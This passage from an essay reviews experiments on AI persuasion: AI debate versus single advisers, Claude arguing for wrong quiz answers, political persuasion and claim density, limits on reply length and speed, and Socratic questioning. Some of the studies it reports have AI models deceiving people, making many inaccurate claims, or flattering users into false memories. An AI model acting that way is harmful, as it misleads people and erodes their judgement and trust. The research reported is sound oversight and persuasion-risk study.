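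Arnesen and colleagues also showed the judge two one-sided cases together, one for each answer, by advisers who had never seen each other's arguments. This closed most of the gap between consultancy and debate. Much of the benefit of a second adviser therefore came from a second selection of evidence, and less from rebuttal. This fits what Khan and colleagues found, which is that judges mostly went wrong because nobody had shown them a passage they needed. A person with only one AI system could try something similar by asking it for the best case on each side, although Arnesen and colleagues did not test this with human judges.

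### Judges who already had an opinion

People have no prior views about the plot of an unfamiliar story, so Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used 121 claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. They recruited as judges 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics. The adviser was GPT-4o, which could cite sources. The judges could ask questions in both consultancies and debates, and each gave a verdict before and after the conversation.

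Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with debate. With consultancy it went from 61.4 to 60.0. The near-zero change hides a lot of movement, which becomes visible when the consultancies are split by what the judge first thought and what the adviser argued:

| Judge's first answer | Adviser argued for | Sessions | Judges right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The right answer | 135 | 89.6% |
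| Wrong | The right answer | 83 | 74.7% |
| Right | The wrong answer | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | The wrong answer | 90 | 18.9% |

The judges had some ability to tell right advice from wrong. When an adviser contradicted them, they changed their minds about 75 per cent of the time if the adviser was right and 51 per cent if it was wrong. But more of the contradicted judges had started out right than wrong, so more of them gave up a right answer (71) than a wrong one (62).

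The judges' overall accuracy of 61 per cent also depends heavily on the adviser being wrong half the time. Judges ended up right in about 84 per cent of the sessions where the adviser argued for the truth and in 37 per cent of those where it didn't. If people treated an adviser that was right nine times in ten the same way, their accuracy would rise to about 79 per cent. Accepting everything it told them would make them right 90 per cent of the time. The experiment tested how well people can tell good advice from bad when they can't rely on the adviser's record, and they did so somewhat, but not well. It therefore doesn't show that asking an AI system for advice is useless.

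After consulting a lone adviser, mainstream judges' accuracy fell from 63 to 56 per cent, while sceptics' accuracy rose from 59 to 64 per cent. When a wrong adviser contradicted a judge's right answer, 39.5 per cent of mainstream judges kept it, compared with 60.9 per cent of sceptics. The sceptics may have been more willing to distrust an official-sounding source, but Rahman and colleagues did not test that. Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven percentage points. Its advantage over consultancy was large for mainstream judges, but among sceptics it was too small to rule out chance.

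### Claude Opus 4.5 as the adviser

Carro and colleagues used a stronger adviser, Claude Opus 4.5, and questions on little-known topics in science and technology. In one, the judge had to decide whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s (the true answer) or paid for research and gave up because the idea was not viable (the false one). An adviser defending the false answer had to argue throughout as if nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. A judge could have exposed this with one question about Concorde, but only a judge who had heard of it would have had reason to ask.

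Each judge took part in only one session. Judges chose an answer and stated their confidence, saw three rounds of argument in turns of at most 100 words, and then chose again. The experimenters told participants not to look anything up.

| | Consultancy (80 people) | Debate (92 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 51.25% | 41.3% |
| Right after | 48.75% | 57.6% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 18 people | 4 people |
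| Changed from wrong to right | 16 people | 19 people |
| Average confidence before | 57 | 58 |
| Average confidence after | 73 | 68 |

In the consultancies, 18 of the 41 people who were initially right (44 per cent) changed to the wrong answer, and 16 of the 39 who were initially wrong (41 per cent) changed to the right one. People were therefore about as likely to give up a right answer as a wrong one. In the debates, 35 per cent of those who were initially wrong changed their answer, compared with only 11 per cent of those who were initially right.

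The rise in confidence may be the more worrying result. People left the consultancies much more confident than they arrived, but no more accurate. Talking with other judges had a similar effect. In another experiment, small groups discussed a debate they had all read, and their confidence rose by about five points while their accuracy stayed at about 62 per cent. After a debate, confidence was some guide to accuracy, since judges who rated theirs at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for all judges.

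Two details make the comparison between the protocols less clear. First, Carro and colleagues describe the judge in a consultancy as someone who asks questions, and they ran the sessions on a chat platform, so the participants presumably typed their own questions, but they don't state this explicitly in their account of the human sessions. Second, the people in the debates only read.

Carro and colleagues tested each group against its own starting point and report no direct test of consultancy against debate for human judges. The final scores differ by nine points, which could easily be chance with groups of this size. The debate group also started below 50 per cent, so it had more errors to correct, and guessing again would have improved its score. But its members don't seem to have been guessing, because hardly any of them abandoned a right answer. Rahman and colleagues did compare the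 two methods directly in a larger experiment, and together the two studies make a fairly good case that debate works better for human judges.

The case for debate is weaker with AI judges. Claude Sonnet 4, judging without an assigned opinion, fell from 84 to 77 per cent in consultancies and from 85 to 79 per cent in debates. GPT-5.2 improved with debate, from 85 to 90 per cent, but three other commercial models showed no significant change, and a small open model, Gemma 3, fell from 72 to 48 per cent. Carro and colleagues think debate may help most when it gives judges facts they lack. Large models probably knew many of the right answers already, and could mainly be talked out of them.

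The same difference may explain why single advisers helped people with the stories but not with COVID-19 or supersonic flight. The story judges knew nothing about the stories at the start but could trust that the quotations were genuine, while Carro and colleagues' judges had no such assurance about anything the adviser told them. But the experiments also differed in their advisers, judges and topics, so this is only a likely reason.

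### A quiz with money at stake

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested live conversation differently in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. People took a quiz of ten two-choice questions, with a reward for accuracy. Some took it alone. Others chatted during the quiz with a partner who tried to steer them to the wrong answer on about half the questions, chosen at random. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person the researchers paid for succeeding. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

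People chose the right answer 88.6 per cent of the time when Claude argued for it, and the wrong answer 45.7 per cent of the time when Claude argued for that. The figures for human persuaders were 85.1 and 35.4 per cent, so Claude's lead was about three times as large when it was misleading people. Compared with people who took the quiz alone, those who talked with Claude were more accurate when it argued for right answers and less accurate when it argued for wrong ones. Being able to answer back and having money at stake did not fully protect them. The researchers' analysis of the chats suggests that Claude was more persuasive partly because it sounded more certain than people do.

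Claude's influence weakened over the course of the quiz, while the human persuaders' did not. Liu and colleagues think the quiz takers were learning that Claude was unreliable. If so, ten questions in a row gave them a record to judge it by, which people questioning an adviser about a single answer did not have. Half of Claude's advice was bad, which is easy to notice. If an adviser misled people only once in fifty answers, or only on matters where they never found out the truth, they would not be able to tell from its record that it was misleading them.

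## AI persuaders limited to short, slow messages

The judges in the consultancy experiments were looking for a right answer, but studies of political persuasion usually use questions whose answers nobody can look up, such as whether Britain should keep its monarchy, and measure how far people's opinions move. Participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after an AI system argues for one side. A control group shows how far opinions would have moved anyway.

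Several of these experiments compare a conversation with a *static message*, a text that people read but cannot reply to, and one of them limits an AI to short replies. None of the experiments can show whether anyone ended up closer to the truth.

### Conversation against a single message

In the largest comparison, AI persuaded people more in conversation than in a text they could only read, which is evidence against the idea that being able to answer back protects them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested how well 19 AI models could persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Most participants exchanged between two and ten turns with a model, but some only read a 200-word message written by one. GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points further in conversation than with its message, making conversation 41 per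 cent more persuasive. For GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.60 points, or 52 per cent.

The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and most people can read 200 words in about a minute. So besides being able to reply, the people who talked with a model got much more argument.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tried to keep the arguments the same across both formats. GPT-4 argued with about 3,700 Americans, either about immigration or about teachers who bring their political views into the classroom. Some read a single message, and others had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued directly for its side. Another model then summarized each text's main argument in one sentence, and the summaries were similar in both formats. The conversation was not clearly more persuasive than the message. On average, each approach moved people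 by roughly 2.5 to 4 points.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of more than about 1.5 points. If a message moves people 3 points, a conversation that is 41 per cent more persuasive moves them only 1.2 points more, which this study could have missed. Its conversations also took a few minutes at most, and the researchers warn that longer ones might work differently. A one-sentence summary also shows what a text argued but not how many supporting facts it gave.

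Two health trials used longer texts. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 915 American adults who had never been screened for bowel cancer. One group read a 642-word AI message, and another talked with a chatbot that used a counselling style and wrote 1,226 words on average. Both raised intention to take a stool test by about 13 points, with no significant difference between them. But the results were compatible with an advantage of up to 4.8 points for the chatbot, which is more than the advantage Hackenburg's team had found for conversation. *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (2025) reports a trial about vaccinating children against HPV, in which parents spent about a minute longer with a chatbot than with ordinary health leaflets.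 After 45 days, only the leaflets still had a detectable effect.

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders from seven studies, including the quiz experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for right and wrong answers. They found no significant difference between conversations and single messages in how AI performed relative to people. This tests whether conversation helps AI more than it helps people, so there could be no difference even if conversation made both much more persuasive. After adjusting for the model and the topic, they found that AI did much better in conversation, but they warn that 12 comparisons are too few to support so many adjustments.

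The experiment with the strictest control of content was very small. In *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 43 people the same five facts about recycling or public transport in an essay, a chatbot conversation or a text-based game. In the chatbot group, 79 per cent said the topic now seemed more important to them, compared with 29 per cent of the essay readers. But only 29 per cent of each group said they were more likely to act, and the groups did not differ significantly in how strongly they now believed that acting would help. In a quiz the next day, the chatbot group averaged 2.93 correct answers out of five and the essay group 2.07, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 14 people in each group.

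### Counting the claims

Conversation may persuade more than a single message mainly because it delivers more information. If so, its advantage would shrink when the message makes the same arguments or runs to several hundred words, which fits most of these results.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested how much information matters in their 2025 experiments by measuring *claim density*, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. GPT-4o counted the claims, and on a sample of messages it agreed closely with professional fact-checkers. The researchers also randomly gave the models one of eight instructions. The most persuasive instruction, to provide plenty of facts and evidence, moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. It did better than telling stories, appealing to people's moral values, or asking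 questions first to get them talking.

Instructions that produced more claims generally shifted people's views more, by about 0.30 points per extra claim. Claim density accounted for 44 per cent of the differences in persuasion between the models, training methods and instructions tested. Among models that commercial developers had trained for conversation, it accounted for 75 per cent.

Information may not explain the whole gap between a conversation and a 200-word message. At 0.30 points per claim, it would take ten extra claims to explain a three-point gap, but the average conversation contained only 5.6. This estimate is rough, because GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 may have made more claims than average and the 0.30 figure comes from comparing instructions, not formats. People may also be persuaded by having their own objections answered, whereas a static message can only address objections guessed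 in advance.

Conversations with more claims also contained more false ones. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62 per cent of its claims, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the most persuasive settings, the models made 22.1 claims per conversation and 29.7 per cent were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16 per cent across all settings. People in the most persuasive settings therefore read six or seven false claims instead of about one, but also about 16 true ones instead of five.

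The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, and it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Models that produce many claims quickly may simply get more of them wrong.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

If volume matters this much, people who have to type their arguments are at a disadvantage, however good they are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The first three covered ten British policy questions, such as whether to raise the pension age or ban social media for under-16s. Participants did not know whether they were talking with a person or an AI. The two sides alternated for at most ten turns, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

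The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had instructions to argue with information. They competed with five classes of human persuader:

- random laypeople, recruited online
- selected laypeople, who had won a four-round persuasion tournament
- elite debaters from world championship debating, who chose their issues, researched them in advance and held about five practice conversations each
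- coached elite debaters, who had also used a training tool to practise against the AI, review their past results and see what the AI would have said at key moments
- professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers

The researchers offered cash bonuses of up to £1,000. AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the elite debaters did, and coaching reduced its lead only to 4.1 points. The canvassers moved people by 6.9 points, and AI's effect was 5.9 points larger.

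Typing probably held the human persuaders back. The elite debaters' replies averaged about 51 words and took about 92 seconds, or 33 words a minute including reading and thinking time. Most people speak several times faster than that, and debaters train by speaking. The software also kept everyone from pasting in text and human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply, so they could not use prepared answers. Hackenburg and colleagues add that all the persuaders were strangers to the people they talked with, and that a friend or a family doctor might do better.

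In these conversations, the persuader argued, and the other person could ask questions, object, or leave after the second turn. In that respect people were better off than an Athenian juror. But neither side had the fixed role of questioner or answerer, and the AI's replies arrived almost at once and averaged 294 words, longer than the answer about oil and dung that Socrates found too long.

### Slowing the AI down

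Socrates wanted Protagoras to slow down for him, as a champion runner might for a slower companion. In their second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down by setting it targets of 51 words and 92 seconds per reply, to match the elite debaters in the first experiment.

The delay was easy to impose, but the models kept only loosely to a word limit. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day. Suppose the debaters averaged *E* words per reply, and a model had averaged *M* words by the time the researchers had collected a share *p* of the conversations they wanted. Its next target was then

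ℓ = (*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*).

With *E* at 51, a model whose replies had averaged 60 words over the first half of its conversations would get a target of 42 words for the rest. The actual replies averaged about 55 words.

| | AI without limits | AI with limits |
|---|---|---|
| Average reply | 294 words | about 55 words |
| Wait for each reply | almost none | about 92 seconds |
| Fact-checkable claims per conversation | about 37 | about 12 |
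| Lead over coached debaters | 4.1 points | 0.0 points |

The AI's lead disappeared. Chance decided which participants talked with the limited version, so the limits themselves very probably caused the drop.

The evidence that the limits worked by cutting information is good but less direct. Participants rated the limited AI about 11.8 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learnt from it. Their ratings for feeling understood and enjoyment fell by only six or seven points, and they found the limited AI more human. Across the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, average claim density predicted persuasion very closely. Once Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for it, they found no clear difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

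But a persuader who makes more claims also writes more, replies to more of what the other person said, and may seem better prepared. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have had to vary the number of claims while keeping the replies the same length.

The limited AI also made more claims for its length. Its replies were less than a fifth as long, but it made about a third as many claims. The only other explanation is that its conversations ran to many more turns, which seems unlikely with such long waits. A length limit would have the least effect on a persuader as concise as Gorgias claimed to be.

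The 2025 results suggest that making 25 fewer claims, at 0.30 points each, would reduce the AI's persuasive effect by 7.5 points, but it fell by only about four. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and issues. Still, the first dozen claims probably persuade people more than the next 25 do. If so, a rule of short answers would have to be very strict to make an AI unpersuasive.

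### What people noticed, and what lasted

People barely detected inaccuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues report a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Nobody asked the participants to check claims, and 37 claims in 14 minutes would have been hard to check anyway. That is one claim every 23 seconds, including the time participants spent writing replies.

Most of the persuasion had worn off when the researchers surveyed the participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the first two experiments and five months after the one with canvassers. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effects had also faded. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

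This is somewhat reassuring if the worry is about permanent changes of mind, but less so if people vote or sign something the next day. It also doesn't show that people had found the mistakes in what the AI told them. They may have forgotten its true claims along with the false ones.

Opinions and actions also respond to different things. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI conversations raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than ten percentage points. AIs instructed to give information about the issue were more effective at changing attitudes but not at getting people to act. The conversations from which people said they had learnt most also changed attitudes most, but were no better at prompting action. Limiting an AI's claims might therefore do more to protect people's opinions than to stop it from getting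 their signatures.

The kind of information may matter, though. In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 and professional canvassers each tried to get people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Claude, which was told to explain what a donation would achieve, was more than three times as effective as the canvassers. Months later, the researchers offered the same people a new £1 bonus and detected no remaining effect on donations.

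### From short messages to short answers

Socrates asked only for short answers, but Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI's replies both short and slow. Either limit could account for most of the effect. Shorter replies leave less room for claims. Slower ones give people time to think, which Cleinias never had when the two brothers questioned him, but they also try people's patience. Six replies at 92 seconds each mean more than nine minutes of waiting. To find out which limit mattered, researchers would also need to test an AI that gives short answers immediately and one that gives long answers slowly.

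A person can easily ask a chatbot to keep its answers under 50 words, but waiting a minute and a half before reading each one takes effort. If the delay caused most of the reduction in persuasion, asking for short answers would help much less than the experiment suggests.

The limited AI was still persuasive. It lost its lead over champion debaters who had researched their issues and trained against the AI that beat them, but it did as well as they did. If the unlimited AI's effect in that experiment was close to 12.9 points, the limited version moved people by about nine, so the limits removed only about a third of the total effect. An ordinary person talking with it still faces a much better arguer, as Polus did with Socrates.

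The experiment also left out the part of Socrates' rule that requires the listener to accept or refuse each step. Participants could ignore a doubtful claim and reply to something else, and nobody recorded what they had accepted. Having to judge each claim might help people notice the weak ones. It might also make them easier to persuade, since Socrates told Alcibiades that he would be most convinced by a conclusion he heard himself state.

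People who changed their views less were not necessarily better off. On questions such as the pension age, someone who changes their mind after reading 37 claims may have good reasons. The participants who talked with the limited AI said they had learnt less. Such reports are not very reliable. In the experiment by Alavi and colleagues, the people who played the game thought they had learnt less than the essay readers did but scored slightly higher in the quiz. Still, people who receive a third as many claims probably do learn less.

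Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how many of the missing claims were true. Short answers mostly leave out facts if the AI is accurate, but they also leave out some falsehoods if it isn't. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some of their models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate. People could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, so they would not know from the conversation alone which AI to ask to be brief.

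## When the AI asks the questions

An AI system can also take Socrates' role and question a person who knows less than it does. It then chooses the steps of the argument, in addition to being better at arguing. Limiting AI persuaders to short, slow messages made them less persuasive, but the same limits might do little to restrain an AI that asks questions, because it may assert almost nothing.

### Beliefs that change when people state them

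Questions can change minds even when the questioner offers no argument. In 1960 the psychologist William McGuire suggested that people hold inconsistent beliefs because they don't think about them together. If so, asking people about related beliefs one after another should make them notice the conflict and remove it. McGuire called this the *Socratic effect*. *Belief formation, organization, and change* (Wyer and Albarracin, 2005) describes how psychologists tested it.

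They use an exact measure of consistency. If C is a conclusion and A is a premise that bears on it, a person's beliefs fit together when

P(C) = P(A) × P(C if A) + P(not A) × P(C if not A).

Suppose a homeowner thinks a new road is 80 per cent likely to bring heavy traffic. She thinks her house is 90 per cent likely to lose value if it does, and 20 per cent likely to lose value if it doesn't. She should put the chance of a loss at 76 per cent (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2). If she says 40 per cent, her beliefs conflict. She can remove the conflict by raising that figure to 76 per cent, or by lowering her estimate of heavy traffic to about 29 per cent.

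In 1972 Rosen and Wyer asked people to report beliefs of this kind in two sessions a week apart, and the answers were more consistent the second time. In 1976 Henninger and Wyer found that this happened only when people had stated the conclusion before the premises. People who began with the premises already gave consistent answers in the first session. Wyer and Albarracin suggest that people find it easier to adjust a conclusion to fit their premises than the reverse.

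This gives a questioner some power. If he asks the homeowner about traffic first, she will probably put the chance of a loss near 76 per cent, but if he starts with her shorter drive to work, she might give a much lower figure. She would be sincere both times, but he would have chosen which of her beliefs she had in mind when she reached the conclusion. Wyer and Albarracin add that beliefs may become harder to change once people have made them consistent, so the order of the questions could have a lasting effect.

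The effect may not be universal. In 2000, Norenzayan and Kim found it among Western participants but not Asian ones. The change is also not always an improvement, since the homeowner's original 40 per cent may have been right.

### Nanda's case for advising through questions

The AI researcher Neel Nanda recommends that people give each other advice by asking questions. He breaks his argument into one to three key steps, turns each step into a question, and asks them one at a time. The questions can be leading, and he often says at the start that he disagrees.

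In one of Nanda's examples, a member of his team wants to start a research project, but Nanda would prefer a software project that would speed up everyone's work. He asks how many days each would take, how much time the software would save, and how that saving compares with the value of the research. If the software would take far longer than he assumed, he learns this from the first answer, before he has made a speech based on that mistake. When an answer surprises him, he repeats it in his own words to check that he has understood.

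Nanda also thinks questions persuade better when he is right, because people get defensive about a conclusion imposed on them but engage with one whose steps they worked out themselves. Socrates told Alcibiades something similar. Nanda adds the condition that the adviser must take seriously the chance that he is wrong and care more about being right than about winning.

Only the first of these benefits depends on the condition. An adviser who has already made up his mind can still persuade people by getting them to produce the steps, while ignoring any answer that ought to stop him. The answerer hears the same questions either way, but he can watch what the adviser does after a surprising answer. Socrates said he would be glad to be refuted, but when Protagoras caught his error about courage, he changed the subject. An adviser who followed Nanda's advice would have stopped to ask what he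 had missed.

Even a sincere adviser learns only what the other person can and will tell him. Nanda's method works best where the other person knows more, as people usually do about their own work and wishes. He gives the example of talking to someone who thinks people could simply unplug a dangerous AI, which he calls unusual because he is mainly passing on what he already knows. The person's answers would show Nanda where the two disagree but would be less likely to show him that he is wrong. An AI adviser could learn much more by asking someone about her job than by asking her about the side effects of a drug.

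Nanda says that newcomers to his field can take him too seriously, and that a mentee may feel too intimidated to correct him. Someone this deferential won't give the unexpected answers the method depends on. His examples are invented, and his evidence that the method works is his own experience.

### Socratic dialogue about guns and abortion

José Ramón Enríquez, a researcher at Stanford, tested AI questioning on political opinions. *Beyond argumentation* (2025) reports two experiments with 5,000 participants. Both were preregistered, meaning the plans were recorded in advance. Participants used deliberation.io, an online platform for research on public discussion.

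In the first experiment, an AI system prompted people to spell out the arguments for their views on gun regulation and mental illness. Other participants wrote a reflective paragraph alone, or used an AI that either helped them regulate their emotions or corrected their grammar. People with extreme positions moderated their views more after the Socratic dialogue than after any of the alternatives. People who give extreme answers often give milder ones when asked again, but that would have happened in the comparison groups too.

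The second experiment compared Socratic dialogue with grammar correction on abortion, handguns and voter identification. People with extreme positions again became more moderate. They also donated more across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments. The effect was largest for abortion, where the two parties' supporters had initially agreed most. A month later, only some of the change remained, and it had barely spread to issues people had not discussed.

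The gun experiment aimed to make people's arguments more reflective and logically coherent, according to its registration, Braley's *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes* (2025). But when Enríquez analysed the transcripts, he found that people had paid more attention to other points of view without improving their arguments. So the dialogue doesn't seem to have worked the way a refutation does.

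The people whose opinions changed most had little confidence in them at the start, tended to follow political leaders, and seldom talked with supporters of the other party. Perhaps they had thought least about the issue and so gained most from reflection. They may also have been the easiest to lead. A moderate position is not always more accurate than an extreme one, so the results don't show that the dialogue brought anyone closer to the truth.

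The platform is already in use outside research. In July 2025 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab announced that Washington, D.C., would be the first American city to use it. Socratic dialogue is one of several tools organisers can include.

### Whether people who felt in control were in control

Participants reported as much agency after the Socratic dialogue as in the other conditions, and Enríquez takes this to suggest that they kept their autonomy. But the dialogue influenced extreme opinions more than one of those conditions, in which an AI corrected grammar. Either the questions left people free to decide, or self-reported agency can't detect the kind of influence that questions have.

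*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) offers a stricter standard, under which a technology undermines agency if it distorts the information people need, limits their options without their knowledge, or presses them towards a particular conclusion. People might notice heavy pressure, but not a hidden limit. The homeowner who answers questions about traffic, for example, has no reason to feel that anyone has kept her from thinking about her drive to work.

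*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) describes a related dilemma for people facing complex decisions. Without help, they may be too overwhelmed to act, but if they let an AI frame their choices, whoever controls the framing may end up controlling them.

People saying they felt pushed is a good reason to look for a problem, but reports of feeling free rule out only the more obvious kinds of steering. A better test would give some participants deliberately slanted questions and check whether they felt less in control than the others. If they did not, we would learn very little from equal ratings in an ordinary experiment.

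The design of the Stanford dialogue is more reassuring than the ratings. The AI asked people to supply their own arguments, which gave them much more freedom in how they answered than Socrates gave Polus. Someone checking for bias could also read the questions to see whether the AI had challenged both sides equally hard.

### Questions compared with facts

Experiments on political opinions have not found that an AI persuades better by asking questions than by stating facts, even though people may be more easily persuaded by steps they produce themselves. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues told some of their models to use *deep canvassing*, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views, listens, and only then argues. These models were significantly less persuasive than models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Listening probably took up turns that the other models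 used to present facts.

Deep canvassing differs from Socrates' method because its questions only find out what people think, and the persuading comes later. Argyle and colleagues tested something closer to his method. According to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026), one version of their chatbot asked reflective questions meant to help people convince themselves. Its effect fell within the same narrow range as the other versions' effects, so any advantage from asking questions must have been small.

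In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, human persuaders said after 71 per cent of their conversations that they had relied less on facts than on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones led by facts, and AI outdid them by 6.0 points. But this is weak evidence about questions alone, because the persuaders chose their own approach and the figure groups storytellers with questioners.

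None of these experiments tested Nanda's claim directly. He was comparing asking questions with telling people outright that they are wrong. He was usually talking to people who knew him, often about their own plans, while the participants in the experiments discussed public policy with a stranger or a machine. Still, the results don't support the idea that questions are an especially powerful way to change political opinions. An AI is probably more likely to persuade someone with facts than with questions.

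### Questions that expose a fault and questions that plant one

Earlier experiments show that AI questions can make people's judgement better or worse. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had 204 people judge whether statements on divisive social topics were logically valid. Some of them received an AI's information about a statement in the form of a question. They were better at spotting flawed statements than people who got no help, and even than people who got explanations from an AI that was always right. The experiment doesn't show how questions from an AI that was wrong would have affected people's judgement.

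In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues used questions to mislead people. One of the researchers, Elizabeth Loftus, had shown decades earlier with John Palmer that people who watched a film of a car accident estimated different speeds depending on whether the question said the cars "hit" or "collided".

In the new experiment, 200 people watched a silent security video of a shop robbery, which they could not pause. Most of them then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, including five misleading ones. One misleading question was whether there was a security camera in front of the store where the robbers "dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot.

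Some people answered the questions on a written form, and others answered a chatbot that only asked the questions. A third group talked with a chatbot instructed to agree with every answer and reinforce it. If someone said yes to the question about the camera, this chatbot confirmed the answer, added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle, and praised the person's attention to detail. A control group went straight to the memory test. The table gives the average share of the five false details that people in each group remembered as real.

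| Group | Straight afterwards | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot that only asked | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The difference between the form and the simpler chatbot could easily be chance, so talking with a machine may do no harm in itself. The agreement and praise probably caused the extra harm. People who talked with the agreeable chatbot were also about twice as confident in their false memories as the control group, and they remained more confident a week later. Their confidence in true memories was no different from the control group's, so they had no general feeling of certainty that might have warned them.

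The trick works because the question asks about a camera and takes the car, the false detail, for granted. Whether the witness answers yes or no, he accepts that there was a car. To reject it, he has to dispute something nobody asked him about, and he can't do that with a bare yes or no. "There was no car" is a short answer, but Euthydemus would have complained that it went beyond the question.

Accepting every answer also doesn't show that a questioner is ready to be wrong. The chatbot agreed with whatever people said about the camera, but no answer could have led it to drop the car. It was following instructions, but Enríquez and colleagues warn that language models tend to flatter their users even without being told to, and that this can make extreme views more extreme. A chatbot that asked people for supporting arguments and then praised every argument might undo the moderation found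 at Stanford.

The people in Danry's experiment could check the AI's question against the statement they were judging, but Chan's witnesses had only their memory of a two-and-a-half-minute video, and the questions were changing that memory.

Designers have since drawn on the more hopeful result. Microsoft's guidance for AI products, *AI-framed questioning*, cites the questioning in Danry's experiment as a way to keep people from relying on AI too much, but warns that such measures can backfire and need testing with real users. *Questions* (2025) classifies the questions a "reflection machine" could ask people making decisions, using Socratic questioning as one model.

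It is less clear whether such questions teach people to judge better alone. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) gives in its title the main result of a four-week study of fake news. People whose AI asked more guided questions were better at spotting fake news before they got any help (a correlation of 0.46), and those whose AI gave away the answer at the start were worse (−0.31). The study did not assign the questions at random, so guided questions may have taught people to think for themselves, or people who were already good at the task may have led the AI to ask more and tell less.
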